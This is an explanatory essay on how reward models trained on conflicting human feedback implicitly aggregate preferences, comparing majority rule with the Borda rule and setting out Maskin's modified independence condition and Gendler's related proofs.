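# Preference Intensity and the Borda Rule in Reward Models Trained on Conflicting Human Feedback

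## How reward models merge conflicting judgements

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each response to a prompt a single numerical score. Developers of AI systems such as chatbots train reward models on the judgements of human annotators, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better, so the scores depend on some rule for combining conflicting judgements, whether or not the developers chose it deliberately. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, has compared such rules since the eighteenth century. One of its old disputes, which applies directly to reward models, is whether a rule should consider only which option each person prefers or also how strongly they prefer it, known as preference intensity.

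### From choices to scores

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, described in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). A language model receives a prompt and produces two or more responses. An annotator compares two of them and marks the better one. Where annotators rank a longer list, developers often break the ranking into pairs. The developers then pool choices from many annotators on many prompts and fit one reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

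To fit scores to choices, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of responses x and y, then

P(annotator prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising a loss, summed over all the choices in the data:

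loss for one choice = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response already scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the chosen response's score falls further below the other's.

If ten annotators compare x and y on one prompt and seven choose x, the total loss is 7 log(1 + exp(−d)) + 3 log(1 + exp(d)), where d is the gap r(x) − r(y). The loss is 6.93 at d = 0, 6.13 at d = 1 and 7.27 at d = 2. It is lowest at d = log(7/3), or about 0.85, where the predicted probability of choosing x is exactly 70%, the same as the share of annotators who chose it.

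The last stage of training can magnify a gap of 0.85. In an idealised case described by Halpern and colleagues, the finished language model gives each response its original probability multiplied by exp(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the response's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If x and y are the only two responses and start out equally likely, β = 1 yields odds of 7 to 3 in favour of x, matching the annotators. With β = 5 the odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so the model gives y only about once in 70 responses, although three annotators in ten preferred it.

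### Noise or difference of opinion

Two different situations can produce the same seven-to-three split. The ten annotators may share one taste, each picking x about seven times in ten because the comparison is close and their attention wanders. Or seven may firmly prefer x and three firmly prefer y, and each would give the same answer if asked again. The loss is the same in both cases, and so is the fitted reward gap.

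The meaning of the gap depends on whether the annotators share a taste. If they do, there is a common opinion to estimate, and more data will improve the estimate. If they are divided, there is no common opinion, and the score determines whose preference prevails. Reward modelling then becomes what Halpern and colleagues call preference aggregation. An and Du (2026) generalise the point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, where they argue that a loss function that pools many people's judgements acts as an implicit rule for combining them.

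Annotation data contain both clashes of values and inconsistent judgements by the same person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and covers one rather subtle kind of judgement, but it is enough to rule out treating every split vote as a clash of values.

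Noise does not seem to explain most disagreement, though. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as divisive if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divisive. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as the length or complexity of a response, or a prompt open to more than one reading. Outright errors in a response played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. The sorting was a matter of judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately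 well when they labelled the same examples. Still, an annotator who wants a short answer and one who wants a long answer can disagree without either being mistaken.

The same researchers tested how reward models score such pairs. In the ten-annotator example, a split vote leads to a smaller gap than a unanimous one. Their Bradley–Terry models, which had to generalise to pairs outside the training data, mostly lost this distinction. The gaps on divisive pairs resembled those on pairs where annotators agreed, even when training used every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

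Differences over values are harder to see in ordinary datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had picked to differ along a known dimension of values, such as secular versus traditional. In every country, substantial numbers of people leaned each way. The survey shows that people disagree when responses differ in values. It doesn't measure how often a typical pair of responses differs in this way, because the researchers selected the responses to bring out such differences.

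The date of Malaysia's independence could be 1957 (Malaya) or 1963 (the formation of Malaysia), so two defensible answers compete for one top score. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in a study where 20 Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses won a majority, but this percentage mainly reflects how lenient the judges were. Participants accepted about 65% of all the responses they saw, and random acceptances at that rate would also produce at least two majority-backed responses on roughly 80% of prompts.

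### Majority rule, Borda and Arrow's theorem

When annotators really disagree, a developer's task is like designing a voting system, so the terms of voting theory apply. A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's rankings of the options into one collective ranking. Its input is ordinal data, which record only which option a person prefers, while cardinal data also record by how much.

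Majority rule, the most familiar candidate, places x above y if more people prefer x to y than the reverse. An option that beats every other option in these head-to-head votes is called a Condorcet winner. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 that there may not be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard example. One person ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. This is a Condorcet cycle, and majority rule produces no ranking when one occurs. A reward model cannot reproduce a cycle, since r(x) > r(y) > r(z) > r(x) is impossible for numbers, so its scores must go against a majority or tie on at least one pair.

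Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option points for its place in each person's ranking, with equal steps between places. With three options, first place earns three points, second place two and last place one. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin considers an electorate in which 45% rank x first, z second and y last, while 55% rank y first, x second and z last. If the voters are replaced with 100 annotators, the count is as follows.

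| Option | Points from each of 45 annotators | Points from each of 55 annotators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 245 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 210 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 145 |

Here y is the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival by 55 votes to 45. But the Borda rule puts x first, because everyone ranks x first or second while 45 people rank y last. Ranking the options by their average win rate against the others gives the same order: 72.5% for x, 55% for y and 22.5% for z.

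If the 45 annotators move z to the bottom, their ranking becomes x, y, z. Then y gains 45 points and finishes on 255, ahead of x on 245, even though nobody has changed their mind about x and y. The Borda rule therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which majority rule satisfies. IIA requires that the collective order of x and y depend only on how each person orders x and y. The condition is appealing because opinions about z seem to have no bearing on whether x is better than y.

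In 1950 and 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which social welfare functions satisfy IIA and three conditions that look even milder. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to return a ranking whatever rankings people submit. The Pareto principle requires it to rank x above y if everyone prefers x to y. Non-dictatorship requires that no single person's strict preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that no social welfare function meets all four conditions when there are three or more options. Majority rule fails unrestricted domain because it can produce cycles instead of a ranking, and the Borda rule fails IIA.

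Many theorists have responded by asking which condition to give up. Maskin would give up IIA. He argues that where people rank z is evidence of how strongly they prefer x to y. He also argues that Borda is the only rule that satisfies a few other requirements and modified IIA, a weaker condition that lets the rule use this evidence. This matters for AI because Bradley–Terry training, under ideal conditions, already ranks responses in Borda order.

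### Three questions about intensity

The phrase "how much people care" covers three separate questions, and an answer to one need not help with the others.

Maskin's argument starts with how strongly one annotator prefers x to y on a given prompt. Developers can try to record this strength directly, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where annotators could mark a response as "slightly better" or "much better". Or they can try to infer it, as Maskin proposes, from the number of places between x and y in a longer ranking.

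Weighing one prompt against another is a separate problem, which arises even when only one person's preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two language models. One corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt; the other is slightly more polished on two others. The polished model wins two comparisons to one, but if the correction is worth 100 units and each bit of polish 0.2, counting wins picks the wrong model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the model its developer most prefers. How often people choose a response doesn't show how much the choice matters either. Almost everyone will choose a response without a glaring spelling mistake over the same response with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Under Bradley–Terry, both near-unanimous votes imply the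 same large gap in score. A Borda count within each prompt doesn't measure importance either, because first place earns as many points on a trivial prompt as on a grave one.

Weighing preferences by intensity also requires comparing them between people. If each of the three annotators who prefer y has four times as much at stake as each of the seven who prefer x, choosing y does more good in total, by twelve units to seven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have shown that weighting each vote by the voter's stake maximises total utility in a choice between two options. But this presupposes a common unit for measuring stakes, and Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen thought that such comparisons could be justified, and even necessary, when judging what is best for a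 society. Measuring each person separately with more precision does not resolve the dispute, because one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better" even when both report sincerely.

The Borda rule has this problem too, even though it uses only rankings. Maskin points out that two people who rank y one place above x cancel out one person who ranks x two places above y. Every step in a ranking counts the same, no matter who made the ranking or why. A developer with conflicting judgements therefore has to decide whether intensity should count at all and, if so, whether Borda's equal steps are the right way to count it.

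## Maskin's argument for letting preference intensity count

IIA prevents a losing candidate from changing who wins an election by drawing votes away from a similar candidate. Maskin considers this a good reason to want IIA, but he objects that it also forces a voting rule to ignore how strongly people feel. He argues that a weaker condition gives the same protection without this restriction.

### What IIA protects against

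Maskin illustrates the problem with a simplified version of the 2016 US Republican presidential primaries, in which the candidates are Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and John Kasich. He compares two sets of rankings.

| Share of voters | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

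Many of the primaries used plurality rule, which counts only voters' first choices. In scenario 1, Trump wins with 40%, ahead of Kasich on 35% and Rubio on 25%. Yet 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. Trump wins only because Kasich and Rubio split that 60%.

In scenario 2, Rubio's supporters have moved him to the bottom of their rankings but still prefer Kasich to Trump. Now 60% of voters rank Kasich first, so almost any reasonable rule will rank him above Trump. If the rule also satisfies IIA, it must rank Kasich above Trump in scenario 1 as well, because no voter changes the order of these two candidates between the scenarios.

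Rubio is a spoiler in the usual sense, because Kasich would win without him but Trump wins when he runs. Arrow's framework has a fixed list of candidates, so nobody can enter or withdraw. Maskin therefore treats a candidate whom everyone ranks last as one who isn't running. In his formal definition, A spoils the election for B if B finishes ahead of C when every voter ranks A last, but C finishes ahead of B when some voters move A to first place and keep the other candidates in the same order. Scenarios 1 and 2 differ in exactly this way.

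### What IIA rules out

The drawback of IIA appears in the earlier example, Maskin's scenario 3, where 45 people rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z. Borda puts x above y there, but it puts y above x in scenario 4, where the 45 people rank x, y, z instead.

The result flips because the 45 people who prefer x rank z differently in the two scenarios. Each of them adds two points to x's lead over y in scenario 3, where they rank z between the two, but only one point in scenario 4, where they rank z below both. Each of the other 55 adds one point to y's lead in both scenarios. So x leads by 90 − 55 = 35 points in scenario 3 and trails by 55 − 45 = 10 in scenario 4.

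IIA forbids such a flip. Maskin replies that the worry about split votes doesn't apply here, since nobody ranks z first in either scenario. The position of z may also be informative, because people who place z between x and y probably see a larger difference between x and y than people who rank them side by side. Someone who thinks intensity has no place in elections might still want it to count when a society chooses between policies, and Arrow's framework covers both.

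*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a paper on training language models, uses the same pattern to argue against Borda. In its example, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Borda puts red first with seven points, against six for blue and two for green. The paper calls this counterintuitive because three of the five people like blue best. But those three rank red second, while the other two rank blue last, so the minority may care more about the choice between red and blue than the majority does. Maskin can rely on that possibility only if he shows that places in a ranking are evidence of intensity.

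### Why an option in the middle is evidence

Suppose an observer knows how a person ranks x, y and z but not how much the person values each. These values are called utilities and written u(x), u(y) and u(z), and a larger difference between two utilities means a stronger preference. The observer treats the three utilities as a random draw from a joint probability distribution p, where p(a, b, c) is the probability that u(x) = a, u(y) = b and u(z) = c.

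Maskin makes one assumption about p, that it is exchangeable: swapping the values among the options leaves the probability unchanged, so p(a, b, c) = p(b, a, c) = p(c, a, b), and so on for every reordering. For example, the observer may know that one option is worth 10 to the person, another 6 and the last 0, but must have no idea which is which.

From this assumption Maskin derives an inequality, where E stands for the expected, or average, value:

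E[ |u(x) − u(y)| when z is between x and y ] > E[ |u(x) − u(y)| when z is not between them ]

To see why it holds, take a person who prefers x to y and any three utilities r > t > s. There are three ways to assign them.

| Place of z | u(x) | u(y) | u(z) | Probability | Gap between x and y | Gap if the values are 10, 6, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between x and y | r | s | t | p(r, s, t) | r − s | 10 |
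| Below both | r | t | s | p(r, t, s) | r − t | 4 |
| Above both | t | s | r | p(t, s, r) | t − s | 6 |

Exchangeability makes the three probabilities equal. The gap r − s is the largest because it runs from the highest value to the lowest. This is true for every trio of values, and each trio has the same weight in all three rows, so it remains true after averaging. The same argument, with x and y swapped, applies to a person who prefers y to x.

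The table also shows that the expected gap with z in the middle is exactly twice the expected gap when the observer knows only that z is not in the middle, since (r − t) + (t − s) = r − s. Borda scoring matches this ratio, with a gap of two points in the first case and one in the second. With more than three options, a larger rank gap still implies a larger expected difference in utility, but the difference need not grow in equal steps. If four options are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, those one place apart differ by 3.3 on average, those two places apart by 9, and those three places apart by 10.

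The inequality is not enough to show that x should win in scenario 3. It compares one person's expected gaps under different rankings, but choosing between x and y requires weighing 45 people's gaps against those of 55 others. Suppose everyone's utilities are on a common scale, with 10 for a first choice, t for a middle choice and 0 for a last choice. If x is chosen over y, the 45 people gain 10 units each and the 55 lose 10 − t each. Total utility is higher with x only if 450 > 55(10 − t), that is, if t is above about 1.8. Borda therefore picks the better option for most values of t, but it picks the worse one when people like their first choice far more than the other two, even though Maskin's inequality still holds.

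### Choosing the rule before knowing the options

Maskin defends exchangeability by arguing that a society chooses its voting rule long before it knows what the options will be. The assumption looks implausible for most real choices, because anyone following an election knows something about the candidates, such as which one is the compromise that few people love or hate. But when the society is choosing the rule, x, y and z are equally likely to be the compromise, so the labels carry no information. *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Maskin, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the same reason for the assumption.

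This defends the rule as a general policy, but the inference can still fail in a particular case. If z turns out to be almost identical to y, its place between x and y is poor evidence that x and y are far apart, yet a rule fixed in advance will still count it as evidence. The defence is also weaker if the people choosing the rule can predict what kinds of options it will be applied to, as developers of reward models may be able to do with near-duplicate responses.

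Maskin also claims that his inequality is the only inference of its kind that the observer can make without knowing more about p. For example, the observer cannot tell whether the gap between x and y is larger when z is above both or when it is below both. With utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the gap is 6 when z is above and 4 when it is below. With utilities of 10, 4 and 0, the gap is 4 when z is above and 6 when it is below. A rule that gives more weight to the step from first to second place than to the step from second to third therefore needs further justification. Plurality rule is the extreme case, because it gives points only for first place.

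### The modified condition

Maskin's replacement for IIA lets a rule use this one kind of evidence. It concerns two options, x and y, and two profiles, where a profile is a complete set of everyone's rankings. Modified IIA (MIIA) applies when:

1. each person ranks x and y in the same order in both profiles; and
2. each person ranks the same number of options between x and y in both profiles.

The collective order of x and y must then be the same in both profiles.

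The first requirement alone would give ordinary IIA. The second weakens the condition, because fewer pairs of profiles meet both. *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests "middle IIA" as a better name, since a third option can affect the order of x and y only by moving into or out of the space between them.

MIIA allows the Borda result to flip between scenarios 3 and 4, because the 45 people rank one option between x and y in scenario 3 and none in scenario 4. The Borda rule always satisfies MIIA, because the points that a person adds to x's lead over y depend only on which of the two they rank higher and how many options they rank in between.

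Plurality rule violates MIIA because it puts Trump ahead of Kasich in scenario 1 and behind him in scenario 2. No voter ranks Rubio between the two in either scenario, and no voter changes their order of Kasich and Trump, so MIIA requires the same collective order in both. The Borda rule puts Kasich ahead by 20 points in each scenario (235 to 215 in the first, 260 to 240 in the second).

Runoff voting also violates MIIA. Under this rule, the top two candidates face each other if nobody wins a majority of first places. It passes the previous test because Kasich reaches the runoff in scenario 1 and beats Trump by 60% to 40%. Maskin therefore swaps the sizes of the two smaller groups, so that 35% rank Rubio first and 25% rank Kasich first. Kasich is now out after the first round, and Trump beats Rubio by 65% to 35%. If Rubio's supporters move him to the bottom of their rankings, Kasich wins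 outright with 60%. The winner changes from Trump to Kasich even though nobody has changed their order of Kasich and Trump or placed Rubio between them. Instant-runoff voting, which drops the candidate with the fewest first places and repeats the count, fails in the same way.

Any rule that satisfies MIIA is free of spoilers in Maskin's sense. When voters move A from the bottom of their rankings to the top, the number of options between B and C stays the same, so the collective order of B and C cannot change.

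Maskin defines a spoiler narrowly. In scenario 4, everyone ranks z last, which by his convention means that z isn't running, and y wins. In scenario 3, 45 people have moved z into the middle, and x wins. So z changes the winner even though it loses. Maskin doesn't count z as a spoiler because nobody moves it to the top and it takes no first-place votes from y. Marginal Revolution concludes that Borda takes account of intensity while avoiding spoilers. This is right under Maskin's definition, but wrong if a spoiler is any losing option whose presence changes the winner. A supporter of Borda can answer that z's arrival revealed how strongly the 45 people prefer x to y, but must assume that they ranked z sincerely and did not put it there just to push y down.

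Letting intensity count also means that a majority will sometimes lose. Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, try to measure this trade-off. When Borda and majority rule disagree about two options, the loss from following the majority is the Borda winner's lead divided by its points. The loss from following Borda is the majority's lead divided by the number of people in the majority. They find that majority rule has the lower expected loss. In scenario 3, though, their measure favours Borda. With their points of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 35/145, or 24%, from following the majority and 10/55, or 18%, from following Borda. But if the points are 3, 2 and 1, which always produce the same Borda ranking, the loss from following the majority falls to 35/245, or 14%, and the measure favours majority rule. Because it depends on an arbitrary choice of points, the measure is weak evidence for either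 rule. Nitzan and Nitzan also object, more convincingly, that Borda assigns utilities in an arbitrary pattern that depends only on rank, and assumes the same pattern for everyone.

### Earlier versions of the condition

Maskin first published the idea in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (2020), in a journal issue in memory of Arrow. That paper's version of the primary election example used Ted Cruz instead of Rubio. The paper made the point about intensity more cautiously, as something a supporter of Borda might say in reply to Arrow, and did not support it with an inequality.

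The 2020 condition was also weaker, because it required the collective order of x and y to stay the same only if exactly the same options lay between them in both profiles. The later version requires only that the number of options between them be the same. With three options this makes no difference. With four, suppose that a person changes their ranking from x, w, y, z to x, z, y, w. Only the 2020 condition would allow the collective order of x and y to change. Exchangeability supports the stricter version, because if the names of options carry no information about their value, it shouldn't matter which option is between x and y.

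The mathematician Donald Saari had proposed the same count of intervening options in the 1990s, under the name "intensity of irrelevant alternatives". Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem*, an entry adapted from an article by Saari, gives a different argument for it. Under IIA, a rule must handle each pair of options separately, so it cannot use the fact that each person's preferences form a consistent ranking. For example, the three people in a Condorcet cycle favour x over y, y over z and z over x, each by two votes to one. Two people who each hold all three of those preferences, which are inconsistent, and a third who holds the reverse of each would produce the same counts, so a rule that relies on those counts cannot distinguish consistent voters from inconsistent ones. The number of options between x and y restores some of the missing information, because it has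 meaning only if a person has a ranking. Saari's argument does not depend on exchangeability, but it also gives no reason to read rank gaps as intensity.

Maskin describes MIIA as both necessary and sufficient for taking account of intensity. It is necessary because a rule cannot use his inequality unless IIA is relaxed at least this far, and sufficient because relaxing IIA further would not allow any more inferences about one person's intensities. However, MIIA permits a rule to respond to rank gaps but does not require it to. Majority rule satisfies MIIA while ignoring rank gaps, although it can produce cycles instead of a ranking. Maskin therefore needs other requirements to single out Borda.

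## The proofs that single out the Borda rule, and their limits

Almost every familiar voting rule already meets the requirements that Maskin adds to MIIA. He proves that a continuous social welfare function satisfies unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency if and only if it is the Borda rule. Arrow's other two conditions, the Pareto principle and non-dictatorship, follow from these six.

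The theorem assumes a continuum of voters, an idealised electorate so large that shares of people replace head counts. A share can be any number from 0 to 1, whereas 100 people cannot divide into exact thirds. This matters because the proof works by finding ties, and the ties it needs always exist with a continuum.

### The other axioms

Three of the axioms come from Kenneth May's 1952 explanation of why majority rule is so compelling when there are only two options. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if people exchange rankings, so nobody's ranking counts more than anyone else's. Neutrality requires equal treatment of the options, so if x and y swap places in everyone's ranking, they must also swap places in the collective ranking. Positive responsiveness requires that x never fall relative to y because some people have moved x up. It also requires x to come out ahead if the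 two were tied and some people switch from preferring y to preferring x.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that satisfies all three. If half the people prefer x and half prefer y, swapping the names of the options gives the same split with different people on each side, so the options must tie. By positive responsiveness, any shift away from an even split then decides the result. Maskin's proof similarly uses symmetry to find the ties and responsiveness to decide every other case.

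Ranking consistency is a weak form of a condition that Peyton Young used in 1974 to characterise the Borda rule in a different way. Young's condition requires that if x is a top option for each of several separate groups, it is also a top option for all of them together. Young showed that, given unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality, only scoring rules satisfy this condition. Scoring rules, such as Borda and plurality, give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking.

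Maskin's version applies only if every group arrives at the same complete ranking without ties. The top option in that ranking must then also come first when the groups are combined. Instant-runoff voting meets this condition, although it fails Young's. If every group eliminates the options in the same order, the first option eliminated has the fewest first places in each group and therefore in total, and the same is true in every later round. Maskin checks about a dozen rules from voting theory in this way and knows of none in actual use that fails.

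The last requirement, continuity, means that if x ranks strictly above y, it must stay above y when the shares of people holding each ranking change by a small enough amount.

The theorem needs every one of these conditions. For each, Maskin gives a rule other than Borda that satisfies all the rest.

| Condition dropped | A rule that satisfies the others |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority rule |
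| MIIA | Runoff voting or instant-runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Borda with extra weight for some people's points |
| Neutrality | Borda with a bonus point from each person for one favoured option |
| Positive responsiveness | A rule that always declares all options tied |
| Ranking consistency | A three-option rule that weights people by how common their kind of ranking is |
| Continuity | Borda, except at one tied profile and the profiles that result from renaming its options |

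Only the second row contains methods that countries use to elect presidents and parliaments. This supports Maskin's claim that MIIA is the axiom that distinguishes Borda from other standard voting rules.

### The proof for a Condorcet cycle

Suppose first that everyone holds one of the three rankings in a Condorcet cycle.

| Ranking | Position of x relative to y |
|---|---|
| x, y, z | One place above |
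| z, x, y | One place above |
| y, z, x | Two places below |

Suppose a third of the people hold each ranking and the rule puts x above y. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x turns each of the three rankings into another of the three. A third of the people still hold each ranking, so by anonymity the collective ranking cannot change. But neutrality requires the same renaming in the collective ranking, so the rule must also put y above z. A second renaming shows that it must put z above x. These three results form a cycle, which is not a ranking. Putting y above x leads to the same contradiction, so x and y must tie.

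MIIA implies the same tie in other profiles. A person who switches from x, y, z to z, x, y still ranks x one place above y, so the switch cannot affect the result between x and y. So x and y tie whenever exactly a third of the people hold the ranking y, z, x, however the other two thirds divide between x, y, z and z, x, y.

Positive responsiveness decides the remaining cases. If fewer than a third of people hold the ranking y, z, x, then some people have switched from preferring y to preferring x compared with the tie, so x wins. If more than a third hold it, y wins.

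The Borda rule gives exactly these results. Each person with one of the first two rankings adds one point to x's lead over y, and each person with the third subtracts two. If 30% of people rank x, y, z, another 30% rank z, x, y, and 40% rank y, z, x, then 60% prefer x to y, but y finishes ahead by 80 − 60 = 20 points for every 100 people.

This argument does not use ranking consistency or continuity. It also does not depend on the difference between IIA and MIIA, because everyone in the cycle who prefers x to y ranks x one place higher, and everyone who prefers y to x ranks y two places higher. Arrow's own condition, IIA, therefore leads to Borda on these profiles.

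### From the cycle to every ranking

If people can hold any of the six rankings of three options, four shares contain everything that MIIA allows a rule to use when it compares x with y. Let x₂ and x₁ be the shares of people who rank x two places and one place above y, and let y₂ and y₁ be the shares who rank y two places and one place above x. The two options tie under Borda when

2x₂ + x₁ = 2y₂ + y₁

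Maskin calls the set of profiles at which a rule ties x and y the rule's indifference curve. Most of his proof shows that any rule meeting his conditions must tie x and y wherever Borda does.

Symmetry alone settles four of these ties. In two of them, half the people prefer x and half prefer y, with everyone ranking their preferred option one place higher in the first tie and two places higher in the second. The argument for these is essentially May's. The other two come from Condorcet cycles, where two thirds of the people rank one option one place above the other, and the remaining third rank it two places below. Every other Borda tie is a mixture of these four.

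For example, suppose that out of every 12 people, three rank x two places above y, four rank x one place above y, and five rank y two places above x. Each side contributes ten points, so Borda declares a tie. We can split these people into two groups of six. In one group, three people prefer x by two places and three prefer y by two places. In the other, four prefer x by one place and two prefer y by two places. Symmetry forces a tie in each group. But no renaming of the options leaves the combined profile unchanged, so symmetry does not force a tie among all 12.

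Ranking consistency fills this gap. Because it applies only to groups whose rankings contain no ties, Maskin first changes the rankings of a tiny share of people in each group so that both groups rank x first, y second and z third. This can mean moving z in some people's rankings, which MIIA permits as long as the gap between x and y stays the same. By ranking consistency, x then comes first for everyone together. A different tiny change makes both groups rank y first, x second and z third, so y comes first for everyone. As the changes shrink to nothing, continuity implies that x ranks at least as high as y in the original profile and vice versa, so they tie.

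Suppose such a rule ranked y at least as high as x at a profile where Borda ranks x above y. Let people switch gradually from preferring x to preferring y until x and y tie under Borda. By positive responsiveness, the other rule must then rank y strictly above x. But that rule ties x and y wherever Borda does, which is a contradiction, so the two rules always give the same ranking.

For more than three options, Maskin adds one option at a time and uses similar building blocks. If a share s/(r + s) of people rank x above y by r places, and the rest rank y above x by s places, the two options must tie.

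### Three options without ranking consistency

With three options, the theorem is false without ranking consistency. Gabriel Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed a non-Borda rule that satisfies all the other conditions.

The six rankings of three options form two Condorcet cycles. One contains x, y, z, then y, z, x, then z, x, y, and the other contains the reverse of each. Gendler's rule awards points as Borda does, but multiplies each person's points by a weight that grows with the share of people whose rankings belong to the same cycle. In the version that Maskin gives, x ranks above y if and only if

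(6 + x₂ + y₁)(2x₂ − y₁) + (6 + x₁ + y₂)(x₁ − 2y₂) > 0

Each product covers one cycle. The second bracket is x's Borda lead over y among the people in that cycle, and the first bracket is their weight, which lies between 6 and 7. If the weights were equal, the rule would be Borda. Gendler uses 2 instead of 6, and his proof works for any constant of at least 2.

The rule satisfies MIIA because, with three options, the gap between x and y shows which cycle a person's ranking belongs to. Anyone who ranks x one place above y, or y two places above x, must have one of the three rankings in the first cycle.

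Suppose that 10% of people rank x two places above y, 54% rank x one place above y, and 36% rank y two places above x. The average Borda lead of x over y is 0.20 + 0.54 − 0.72 = 0.02, so Borda puts x ahead. Gendler's formula gives

6.10 × 0.20 + 6.90 × (0.54 − 0.72) = 1.220 − 1.242 = −0.022

so his rule puts y ahead. The 54% and the 36% belong to the same cycle, and between them they favour y by 0.18 points. The extra weight of this larger cycle is enough to overturn x's narrow lead.

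The same percentages can show how the rule violates ranking consistency. Take 200 people in two groups.

| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| x, y, z | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| z, x, y | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| y, z, x | 19 | 53 | 72 |

Gendler's rule ranks the options x, z, y in each group separately, but reverses the ranking to y, z, x when all 200 people are combined. In group 1, the 19 people who put y first have a weight of 6.49, almost the same as the 6.51 of the 20 who put x first. When the groups merge, the 19 join a cycle containing 90% of the electorate, which raises their weight to 6.90 and lowers that of the 20 to 6.10.

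It is hard to see why people's preferences should count for more because others hold rankings from the same cycle, and Gendler himself calls the construction pathological. Still, it proves that MIIA and May's axioms alone do not imply Borda when there are three options. The construction also works with finitely many voters. In Gendler's example with 31 people, 19 rank x one place above y, four rank y one place above x, and eight rank y two places above x. Borda puts y ahead by one point, but Gendler's rule with the constant 2 puts x ahead.

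### Four or more options

Gendler's construction fails once there is a fourth option, w. Someone who ranks x, y, w, z puts x one place above y and y two places above z. With three options, those two gaps would indicate different cycles, so with four, a rule can't use gaps to sort people into the same two groups for every comparison.

Gendler (2025) proves in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that when there are four or more options, only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity and neutrality: the Borda rule, the Borda rule with its ranking reversed, and the rule that always declares all options tied.

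The proof relies on rank gaps adding up. If someone ranks x one place above y and y two places above z, they rank x three places above z. Similarly, if a collective ranking places x above y and y above z, it must place x above z. Gendler combines these two facts to derive results for complicated profiles from simpler ones.

For example, Gendler shows that halving an option's lead never changes the result. Suppose x has an average Borda lead of b over z. He places y in people's rankings so that x leads y by b/2 and y leads z by b/2, with the same distribution of gaps in both comparisons. By MIIA, anonymity and neutrality, x must do as well against y as y does against z. If x beats y, then y beats z, so x beats z. If x ties with y, all three tie.

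A longer argument shows that only the size of the lead matters. The Pareto principle then completes the proof for infinitely many voters. Any small positive lead of x over z can be doubled repeatedly until it lies between 1 and 2. A lead of that size can arise from a profile in which everyone ranks x either one or two places above z, so x must win by the Pareto principle. Therefore x must also win with the original lead.

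The Pareto principle excludes both the reversed Borda rule and the all-tie rule. When everyone prefers x to y, the reversed rule ranks y above x and the all-tie rule ties them. Gendler's version of positive responsiveness excludes only the reversed rule. It requires that x not fall in the ranking when people move it up, and the all-tie rule meets this requirement because its ranking never changes. Maskin's stricter version excludes both rules because it requires a switch of preferences to break a tie.

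The same conclusions hold for any finite number of voters, but the proof is separate and much longer because a finite group does not always divide into equal halves. With infinitely many voters, dropping both the Pareto principle and responsiveness would also allow some artificial rules that depend on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory.

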